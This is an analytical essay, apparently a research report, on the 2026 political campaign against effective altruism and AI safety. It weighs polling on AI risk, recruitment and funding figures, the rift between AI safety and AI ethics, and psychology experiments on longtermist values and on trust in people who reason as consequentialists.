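Several national polls from autumn 2026 overlap with the administration's campaign, which began in mid-September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults over the four days ending on 20 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad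 for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October.

| Poll | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether safe development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
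| Quinnipiac | How concerned they are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% little or not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | How high the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% high |

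The wording explains why 73% of people seem to fear extinction in the Quinnipiac poll and 33% in the ABC poll. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and someone who puts the chance at one in fifty can reasonably be concerned. The ABC poll asked whether the risk was high. The ABC figure is the better measure of how many people expect disaster, while the Quinnipiac figure shows how many would listen to a warning.

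CBS found that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that opinions did not closely follow party lines. Other polls found a wider gap between the parties. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40%, 34% and 24% respectively saw a high risk of extinction. In an Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but most members of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

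Only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether opinion has changed. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who agreed was 36% in August and 39% in September, the highest so far. With samples of about 1,300, the margin of error on the difference between two polls is nearly four points, so the rise may be chance. Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026), which compares that poll with four others. In September, 53% did, a change that is also within the margin of error.

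Polls from before the campaign had similar results. In January, six in ten registered voters told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too fast (*Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026), compared with 64% of all adults who said the same of its development in the Associated Press poll. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with countries such as China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Concern has also grown since 2021. That year, by Roser's account, Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one.

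A president calling AI risk a hoax has therefore not changed many minds. The polls could have missed a fall in concern of two or three points, but probably not one of ten. It is also possible that the Hugging Face break-in raised concern by about as much as the campaign lowered it.

Comparing the parties is one way to separate the effect of the break-in from that of Trump's posts. The break-in was news to everyone, whereas Trump's posts should have affected Republicans most, so if the posts mattered, the gap between the parties should have widened after 14 September. Pew measured a gap of seven points in June, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. The gap was 16 points in ABC's October poll and about 25 in the Associated Press poll. A successful partisan campaign would produce this pattern, but the three polls used different questions, so they cannot establish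 that the gap widened. Democrats had also already become the more worried party by Pew's June survey, and Fox's voters were dividing the same way the previous winter.

The questions were all about AI and did not measure voters' views of effective altruism. Few Americans had heard of the movement in 2022, and people who haven't heard of it are unlikely to reject its policies because of it. The campaign very probably did not reduce overall public support for caution. It is much less clear whether it has started to make AI safety a partisan issue, which was Peter Singer's main fear. Probably the only way to find out is to ask voters in both parties the same question over several years.

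### People and the name they use

AI safety needs recruits, and the backlash might put them off. The best recruitment data come from MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety. MATS began as a side project of some Stanford students, with five fellows in its first group. It now runs several rounds a year with around 100 people in each and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security.

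Grantmakers describe a similar change. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications when he helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. He found plenty in 2024, and in 2025 there were more good applicants than the fund could support. AI received 86% of the money in the 2025 round, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient still says there are more promising projects than people to run them. It also has to compete for grantmakers with AI companies, where safety staff can earn millions of dollars a year.

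None of these figures include people who never applied. MATS has no record of, for example, a conservative engineer who didn't apply because he thinks AI safety is a left-wing cult, or a specialist in discrimination who thinks it is a rich man's hobby. The backlash could have narrowed the range of people who enter the field without reducing their number, and the admissions data would not show it.

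The effective altruism movement fared worse than AI safety. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records that activity on the movement's forum declined for two years before steadying, and that 1,596 people attended a 2025 conference in London, the largest in the series so far. So the movement was recovering before the Pentagon noticed it, and the timing of the decline fits the collapse of FTX better than any other cause.

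Prominent people now avoid the name "effective altruism". Dario and Daniela Amodei have both distanced themselves from it. Tuna, who with Moskovitz has funded more AI safety research than anyone, told Forbes India in *Change agents* that she preferred to "emphasise the ideas over the label". However, some people who avoid the name still have ties to the movement. Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient, reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both signed Giving What We Can's pledge.

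Open Philanthropy's change of name in November 2025 is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving (2025) told newsletter subscribers that the new name better suited a funder and adviser working with many donors. That is plausible, since money from donors other than the founding couple had just doubled and the team that deals with such donors grew from two people to ten. But Semafor tied the change to the bad publicity that followed Politico's articles. Both explanations may be true. If Open Philanthropy wanted to escape the association with effective altruism, changing its name was an odd way to do it, because the old name didn't mention the movement. Its communications team also doubled after the end of 2024. Some of that growth was surely for answering critics, and it is probably the most direct expense the backlash has imposed.

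The backlash has clearly damaged the name "effective altruism", though FTX did most of the damage (high confidence). It has probably not reduced the number of people who want to work on AI safety (moderate confidence). There is too little evidence to judge whether it has changed what kinds of people want to do this work.

### The rift between AI safety and AI ethics

The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics may have deprived both sides of allies. Timnit Gebru and like-minded researchers want developers to document their data, answer for the harm their products do and submit to outside checks. People who fear extinction want most of the same things, and the two groups could have lobbied together for outside checks from 2023. Instead, they spent much of that year disputing whose worry was the serious one, while Congress was holding hearings and was still undecided.

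The quarrel did harm only if a joint campaign would have won something that separate ones lost. The best candidate is federal AI law in 2023 and 2024, because Congress was undecided and both groups had access to it. But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which has had broad support and no comparable feud among its advocates. Industry lobbying and a divided Congress would have obstructed an alliance as well.

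Cooperation between AI safety groups and groups concerned with other harms from AI has worked when they faced a common threat. The ten-year ban on state AI laws would have overridden rules on deepfakes and child protection as well as rules on catastrophic risk. Groups concerned with each of these opposed it, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the final effort to remove the ban, was worried about children online and about Tennessee's musicians, whose voices AI can copy. The ban was removed by 99 votes to 1, a margin AI safety groups would not have won alone. The campaign against later bans that Common Dreams reported also joined the two concerns. Its organisers spoke of chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and Common Dreams warned of possible existential consequences.

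The public does not seem to treat immediate harms from AI and catastrophic risks as rival concerns. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of people were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting by themselves. But 86% wanted independent safety standards, so many people in both groups must have supported them. In earlier experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, warnings of catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

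The rift also has causes besides the backlash. AI ethics researchers were complaining about attention and money before Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL", and some AI safety researchers dismissed them in return. The critique that grew out of this made reconciliation harder, because people accused of inheriting eugenics are unlikely to propose working with their accusers. The most likely loss is in research, where methods for auditing hiring algorithms and for testing chatbots' knowledge of viruses could have developed together. The rift probably did real but modest harm to AI safety, though the size of that harm is very uncertain because nobody can observe the collaborations that did not happen.

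### Where criticism helped

Some of the criticism improved AI safety work, and any estimate of the harm should account for that. SB 1047 is the clearest example. Critics persuaded Wiener to narrow its early drafts, and after the veto, people who had opposed the bill gave advice that helped produce a law Newsom would sign. Whether California is safer as a result depends on how the weaker law in force compares with a stronger bill that was never enacted, but most supporters of SB 1047 would probably prefer the law.

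Critics of the movement's money had a smaller success. Politico's articles made it normal for reporters to ask who pays an AI adviser. The same kind of scrutiny led NBC to add a note about its reporter's funding, though OpenAI had a selfish reason to ask for the note. Transformer now discloses its ties to Coefficient in the middle of an article about effective altruists' money. The complaint that the field depended on a single couple is also weaker than it was. Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the money in the bulletin's figures for 2025 and is on course to supply just over half in 2026. Critics can take little credit for that change, because most of the new money comes from growing AI fortunes.

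The attention may even have drawn people to the movement. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now", Khaleej Times reported. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the New York conference in October, credited the movement's pioneers with getting anyone to take the danger from AI seriously. Public concern now has other sources, including a break-in that effective altruists did not cause, and people who mocked the warnings in 2023 had more reason to listen in 2026.

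## Whether the values themselves provoked the hostility

Opponents of effective altruism often quote its strangest conclusions, about shrimp, trillions of unborn people or conscious machines. If those conclusions caused the hostility, AI safety groups could avoid much of it by keeping away from the philosophy, and anyone who publishes a more ambitious picture of the future should expect more hostility. If the movement's money or plans to regulate AI caused it, changing the philosophy would do little to reduce it.

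A critic may turn against longtermists because of what they hope for, in which case longtermists' values cause the hostility. Or a critic who already opposes them, perhaps because of a bill, may search their writings for passages that will shock an audience. The resulting articles can look identical, so it helps to ask who attacked, when, and whom else they attacked.

### Six attacks compared

| Case | Who attacked | What they named | Their interest | What set it off |
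|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers before FTX | Srinivasan, Crary, Torres | Methods and values | No money at stake; Srinivasan and Crary wanted political change, and Torres had left longtermism | MacAskill's book on giving, then the rise of longtermism |
| TESCREAL | Gebru, Torres | Values and people | Attention and funding for work on present harms | The race to build AGI |
| FTX | Journalists, former colleagues, earlier critics | People, then methods | Mixed; some witnesses hoped for lighter sentences | The bankruptcy of November 2022 |
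| A wealthy few | Cremer and Kemp, later Davis and Stock | People, and the definition of existential risk | Cremer and Kemp feared losing grants | Dependence on a few donors, later Anthropic's share sale |
| Technology industry | Andreessen, Khosla, Sacks | Policies and people | Shares in AI companies | Plans for AI laws, and Altman's dismissal |
| Trump administration | Hegseth, Michael, Sacks, an outside adviser | Policies and people, then values | Growth, share prices, competition with China | Anthropic's contract terms, then Amodei's essay |

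The critics who first criticized values or methods mostly had little to gain, and Cremer and Kemp thought they had something to lose. Those with money or office at stake first criticized policies and the movement's members, as one would expect if the most powerful opponents mainly wanted to prevent an AI slowdown.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and a financial interest does not make anyone insincere. Guillaume Verdon does not fit the pattern well, because he started effective accelerationism in 2022, before Congress was seriously considering laws on advanced AI. His disagreement was about which goals are worth pursuing, though he also had a commercial interest in growth.

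### Objections that came before any quarrel

Srinivasan published her review seven years before FTX failed. Crary gave her talk in 2020, Torres's essays appeared in 2021, and Cremer and Kemp released their paper that December. They all objected to what effective altruists had written, not to a scandal or a bill, so in these cases the values and methods did cause the opposition.

The values mostly provoked argument, though, rather than the organised or widespread hostility that makes a backlash. The movement's funding grew throughout those years, and few Americans had heard of the movement in 2022. Philosophical criticism of a doctrine doesn't usually lead a government department to make posters about it.

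The official campaign's most quotable material was old by 2026. Singer's book on disabled newborns dates from the 1980s, and Bostrom's calculation about lost lives from 2003. The values that the administration says it dislikes had also come up before. In January 2025 Vice-President JD Vance argued on Fox News that people should love their family first, then their neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and only then the rest of the world, which is close to the opposite of Singer's principle. The administration went on to dismantle the government's foreign aid agency, and GiveWell found emergency money for some of the programmes that had lost their funding. Officials who objected to putting foreigners first could have attacked the movement then, but they left it alone for another year.

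Hegseth first mocked effective altruism in February 2026, during a contract dispute, and the slogans followed in September, within days of Amodei's essay. Singer dates the administration's anger the same way, and concludes that it was a response to the movement's work on extinction, not its charity. Yáñez-Richards reports for EFE that Trump and his allies see the warnings as an obstacle to economic growth and a rising stock market. According to the Economist's leader in the Hindustan Times, the administration fears the movement will succeed in "throttling AI".

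DataRepublican, one of the attackers, describes the same order. *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* starts with Coxon's post and the money trail, and only then turns to what she calls the movement's "twists", its concern for future people and for animals. She concedes that the basic idea of helping the most people with the fewest resources sounds like common sense. On her account, people went looking for the ideas because they already distrusted the call for a pause.

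An old belief can still cause new hostility when people first hear of it. Many of DataRepublican's readers probably heard of shrimp welfare for the first time that week and sincerely disliked it. The dates show that a policy dispute started the campaign, but not how much the values contributed to it afterwards.

### Other people who asked for caution

A better test would compare people who want the same policy for different reasons. By September, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had both called for federal action on AI, according to The Straits Times's report on the Reuters poll. Neither is an effective altruist. Sanders, who in December 2025 proposed a halt to building data centres, worries about jobs and the power of billionaires. Bannon worries about workers and the technology companies, and his programme *War Room* employs an editor to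 cover transhumanism as a threat.

Trump has attacked Sanders too, calling him "Crazy Bernie" since 2016. In September Trump wrote of a conspiracy against data centres that pleased only China, a description that fit Sanders's position as well as any effective altruist's. But Trump would insult Sanders whatever Sanders said about AI, so this is weak evidence of how much hostility AI caution provokes by itself.

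Bannon is a more informative case because he is an ally of the president. No official campaign against him over AI became public. Sacks instead accused effective altruists of using groups on Bannon's side of the argument as a front. This let Sacks oppose a policy popular with Trump's voters without criticising them. It also extended the effective altruist label to people who reject nearly everything the movement values, which makes it hard to believe that those values determined who received the label.

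Religious leaders also raised concerns about AI. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to Trump asking him to heed Pope Leo XIV's warnings about AI, and no public quarrel followed. But when the Pope asked people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment that November, Marc Andreessen replied on X with a mocking picture, which he deleted after many people objected.

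Andreessen's reply suggests that a call for restraint is enough to irritate an accelerationist, even when it comes from someone with no interest in digital minds. But values may still matter, because attacking a movement is riskier when most people share, or at least recognise, its beliefs. The Pope had more than a billion Catholics behind him, and Andreessen soon took his joke down. Hardly anybody outside effective altruism felt insulted on its behalf, so officials could mock it with almost no consequences.

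These comparisons are loose because Sanders, Bannon and the Pope differ from Dario Amodei in party, fame and friendships as well as in values, and none of them runs a company that refused the Pentagon's terms. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent are a closer comparison because they pressed for federal oversight of AI from inside the White House. They lost several arguments, but nobody accused them of belonging to a cult.

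### The attack on "woke" AI

The administration also attacked people who share its dislike of longtermism. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The AI plan that the White House published the same day recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. Later that year Trump's order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination.

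These measures targeted the concerns of AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, who reject longtermism. The administration opposed both camps, but it issued a binding order on federal purchasing against AI ethics, while its only known actions against effective altruism were slogans and a memo. An AI critic can therefore attract its hostility without being a longtermist.

Both fields ask the government to restrain AI companies, which supports the view that policy mattered more than philosophy. But officials may still have cared about values, since they objected to diversity programmes on principle long before anyone called a language model "woke". They may have disliked the two sets of values for different reasons.

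The attacks on Anthropic are a clearer sign that the labels were interchangeable. During the contract dispute of February 2026, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", while Hegseth, angry about the same contract, used "defective altruism". A person could hold both woke and effective altruist beliefs, but the two belong to rival camps in the debate about AI.

### Do ordinary people dislike these values?

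Political campaigns mix values with policies, money and party, but psychologists can present people with the values alone. If most people found longtermist conclusions repugnant, the values could cause hostility whenever people learned of them.

The most relevant experiment tests a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked which of the two steps down is worse. With eight billion people alive, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths will say the first is worse. A longtermist will usually say the second is far worse, because the survivors of an 80% catastrophe could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

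Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this question to 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, randomly assigning them to different versions. One version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. Another told them that humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out. The researchers also recruited 71 people, partly through an effective altruism newsletter, who considered existential risk the most important cause.

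| Group | Plain question | Reminder of the long term | A wonderful future if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | — | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | — | 95% |

The figures are the percentages who judged the last step worse, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. On the plain question, longtermists and the public hold nearly opposite views. Most of that gap closes when people are told that the future would be excellent, so the public does not seem to reject the reasoning on principle. Many had apparently not thought about the distant future until someone mentioned it. But they were told that the future would be excellent, and a sceptic would ask how anyone could know that.

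Other versions of the question suggest why people answer the plain one as they do. Among the British participants, 44% judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, and 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The American sample showed a similar effect for zebras, but the effect of sterilisation was too small to rule out chance. Schubert and colleagues think that people ordinarily concentrate on the victims' suffering. That is hardly a repugnant trait, but it explains why Bostrom's phrase "mere ripples" sounds so cold.

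*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. When one group of Americans was asked about extinction risk on its own, 63% agreed that reducing it should be society's highest priority. But when 251 Americans ranked eight issues, they put reducing extinction risk sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans put the chance of extinction this century at 5% (the median answer), and said it would have to reach 30% before reducing the risk should come first.

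Coleman and colleagues then gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method on which Greaves and MacAskill rely. The training did not raise the priority they gave to preventing extinction. So the public disagrees with longtermists about how much extinction matters compared with schools and hospitals. Such disagreements are common in politics and do not usually lead to hatred, for example between people who put health care first and those who put defence first.

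### Happy lives and large numbers

Longtermist calculations also fail for anyone who holds the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people outside philosophy share this intuition, as part of nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

In one of these, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Participants thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy one worsened it. A second experiment with 369 people found the same for an empty world and for one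 of ten billion.

Most participants therefore accepted the premise that, according to Plant, MacAskill had passed off as uncontroversial. Their agreement doesn't make it true, and their answers may depend on the choice they were offered. Adding one blissful person to a bland world is an easy case. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans simply whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was only slightly above the midpoint.

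People were much less enthusiastic about population size. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to choose between civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. Participants who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. Their median ideal population was 1.5 million. Some mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the researchers had excluded anyone who would not accept that there would be no overcrowding.

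Participants also weighed suffering more heavily than happiness. If some of a population were extremely happy and the rest suffered as if under torture, participants wanted about three-quarters to be happy before they thought it better that the population existed. When the researchers described both experiences as mild and equally intense, the required share fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%.

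In these experiments, a future in which more people live happily appealed to most participants, but a future with 10⁴⁵ people probably would not. Critics of longtermism seldom make this distinction, and someone who wants to make the movement look absurd will quote the 10⁴⁵ figure. The experiments measured agreement, not hostility, because no participants were asked about effective altruists or shown a plan that would require them to sacrifice anything.

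### Trust in people who calculate

Other research does measure reactions to a person. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) used the footbridge problem in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. In this problem, the only way to save five workers from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read two people's answers. One would push the stranger, because saving five lives is better than saving one. The other would not, because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

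They then played a trust game with each. A player starts with a small sum and chooses how much to send to the partner. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner may return any share of it or none, so sending money is a sign of trust.

| Dilemma | Sent to the person who refuses to kill | Sent to the person who would kill |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% |
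| Trapdoor: a switch drops the stranger onto the track | 67% | 56% |
| Switch: the trolley is diverted towards one worker | 53% | 59% |

In the first version, 80% preferred to play with the person who refused. The reverse gap in the last row is small enough to be chance. In that dilemma, the one worker dies as a side effect, and his body isn't used to stop the trolley. Everett and colleagues conclude that people distrust a willingness to use others as a means, rather than every decision to save the greater number. A further experiment supports them. In it, a trapped soldier begged not to be left to be tortured, and participants sent more money to someone who would kill him to spare him than to someone who said killing is always wrong.

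Participants who would themselves push the stranger showed no clear preference for a partner who agreed with them. FORRT's register of replications also lists a 2017 replication of the finding by Bostyn and Roets as successful, in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. The finding has limits, however, as the title of Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, indicates. Their study varied features of the dilemma, such as whether the harm is fatal. The trust may also be misplaced. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) reports that people who refused to open the trapdoor were no more trustworthy with real money than those who would open it, although others expected them to be.

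This distrust fits both the reaction to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose colleagues testified that he did not believe in fixed rules against lying or stealing, and Torres's fear of a leader who sacrifices millions for the future. It fits most effective altruists poorly, since their leaders had warned in print against harming people for a greater good. They more typically offend people by helping strangers when they could have helped someone close to them.

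In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested how people judge someone who helps strangers instead of family. In one story, a grandmother named Susan has won $2,000 and can either pay to repair her grandson's car or give the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity that many effective altruists support. In the other, a woman named Janet can either spend a weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild houses after a flood. Each of the 192 participants read one story, in which the woman chose either family or strangers, and rated her from 1 to 7.

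| Rating | Helped her family | Helped more strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Would make a good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Would make a good president | 4.53 | 5.13 |

The White House adviser's accusation that effective altruists put shrimp over families was well chosen. People think less of someone who seems to put family second, even when no legislation or billionaire is involved. In the grandmother's case, 81% of participants thought she should have paid for the car.

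The reaction is mild, though. Participants thought the woman who helped strangers was just as moral, and better suited to be president. Everett and colleagues found across four studies that people preferred partiality in friends and spouses but not in political leaders. Effective altruists in public life seek influence over policy, not friendship, so on this evidence voters might even welcome their impartiality. A nationalist could still object that a president's "family" is the nation, a possibility that neither story tests.

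### From quotation to cause

Campaigners used this material in right-wing articles in 2026. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* accuses the movement of placing a calculation of utility above duties to "family, God, country and truth itself." It cites Singer on newborn infants and a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Amanda Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. It also quotes a supporter's claim that insects, in aggregate, matter more than people. Askell now works at Anthropic, so the 2015 article has become useful to the company's enemies.

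On the left, The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* criticises other parts of the same philosophy. Its main complaint, which doesn't involve God or country, is that maximising returns gives very rich people a moral excuse for becoming richer. Each publication selects what will offend its own readers. But both sides accuse their targets of coming close to eugenics. Dossier says this about Singer's way of ranking lives, and Gebru and Torres say it about transhumanism.

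Polemicists normally choose quotations to suit their audience, and doing so does not prove bad faith. A Christian who rejects Singer's view of newborns has a serious objection. But that objection does not explain the September campaign well when the writer uses it against people who do not share Singer's view, or against a rule that would require companies to test their models.

The movement's values probably made the campaign more effective but did not start it. Officials called Amodei's proposal a gift to China, an attack that did not depend on those values. Concern for shrimp and for trillions of unborn people gave them a way to ridicule the people behind the proposal, and readers with no opinion about export controls or outside evaluators could join in. It is unknown how many readers came to oppose AI safety for that reason, but the polls suggest that few did.

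In the philosophers' case the order was reversed, and their hostility would have survived the repeal of every AI law.

### A better future that few outsiders noticed

A movement that openly tries to design the best possible future might still meet more resistance than one that only tries to prevent disaster. MacAskill's 2025 writing provides a partial test. The *Better Futures* essays, which he published with colleagues, argue that making the future very good deserves far more attention than it gets. That autumn, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he urged the movement to take on the whole transition to a world with advanced AI.

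His list of causes goes well beyond AI safety and includes the character and welfare of AI systems, their economic and political rights, the governance of space, and AI-assisted coups. He suggested that perhaps 15% of the movement's members should work mainly on causes outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more. He admitted that such work could not yet absorb many people.

The reaction he describes came from inside the movement and concerned priorities. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to seize control will see little point in planning what happens afterwards. But he also found that some people who worried about a takeover more than he did agreed, to varying degrees, that the other subjects mattered. Many old friends of the movement liked the idea but said they were too busy to pursue it.

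The essays attracted little attention outside the movement. They contain claims that a hostile editor could have used, such as the idea that an Earth turned into paradise might count as a failure, but the attacks that made news in autumn 2026 did not focus on them. DataRepublican's example of a longtermist calculation came from the older literature, and Dossier's material about lions dated from 2015. If the hope of a flourishing future had provoked the administration, someone in it would presumably have quoted the people who were then writing almost entirely about that hope.

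That silence is weak evidence of tolerance, since people cannot resent essays they haven't read. MacAskill's more widely read book met more hostility in 2022, when a reviewer in The New Republic saw it as a plan for cosmic conquest. Gebru and Torres treat the promise of utopia as central to the TESCREAL bundle. Hostility to a flourishing agenda does exist, mainly among academics and writers on the left, who objected to it even when no law was at stake.

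The technology industry's opposition had a different cause. Andreessen and Verdon also hope for a vast civilisation, so they cannot have turned against longtermists for wanting too large or too strange a future. They wanted to reach a similar future faster, and longtermists were asking for safety tests that stood in the way.

MacAskill attributes the hostility to the movement being "intrinsically" controversial, because it says unpopular things and follows arguments wherever they lead. But his examples are the left's reaction to the movement's billionaires, the right's reaction to SB 1047 and the industry's reaction to Sam Altman's dismissal. In the terms used here, the first and third are complaints about people and the second is a complaint about a policy, so none is a response to a claim about what is good.

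He concludes from this history that members should stop worrying about the movement's brand and argue for what they think true, since the movement will be controversial whatever it does and more controversy will do it little harm. He has a point about honesty, because an organisation that hides its real reasons invites the suspicion that DataRepublican's readers felt when they traced the grants. But he wrote a year before the Pentagon's slogans, and the lions suggest that the harm can come later. An essay that provokes nobody when it is published can still be used by anyone who later has another reason to attack its author or the author's employer.

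Some parts of the agenda would probably provoke more opposition than others. Work on preventing coups addresses The Economist's fear that a small group will control the technology, and might win over people who dislike the movement. Legal rights for AI systems would probably be less welcome, because the White House adviser had already mocked concern for machine minds, and Good Ventures had stopped funding that subject two years earlier, at least partly to avoid trouble. Such rights could also restrict what companies do with their products, which would give the industry a financial reason to object.

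It is easier to guess how the public would respond to the general aim than to these details. Schubert and colleagues described a wonderful future that won over many participants, but its inhabitants were recognisably human. Participants did not have to consider whether a computer program could be happy, or whether a peaceful Earth that never settled space would have wasted most of its potential. An experimenter could describe each of these futures to a different group and ask what participants thought of someone who campaigned for it and, separately, of someone who campaigned to slow AI down.
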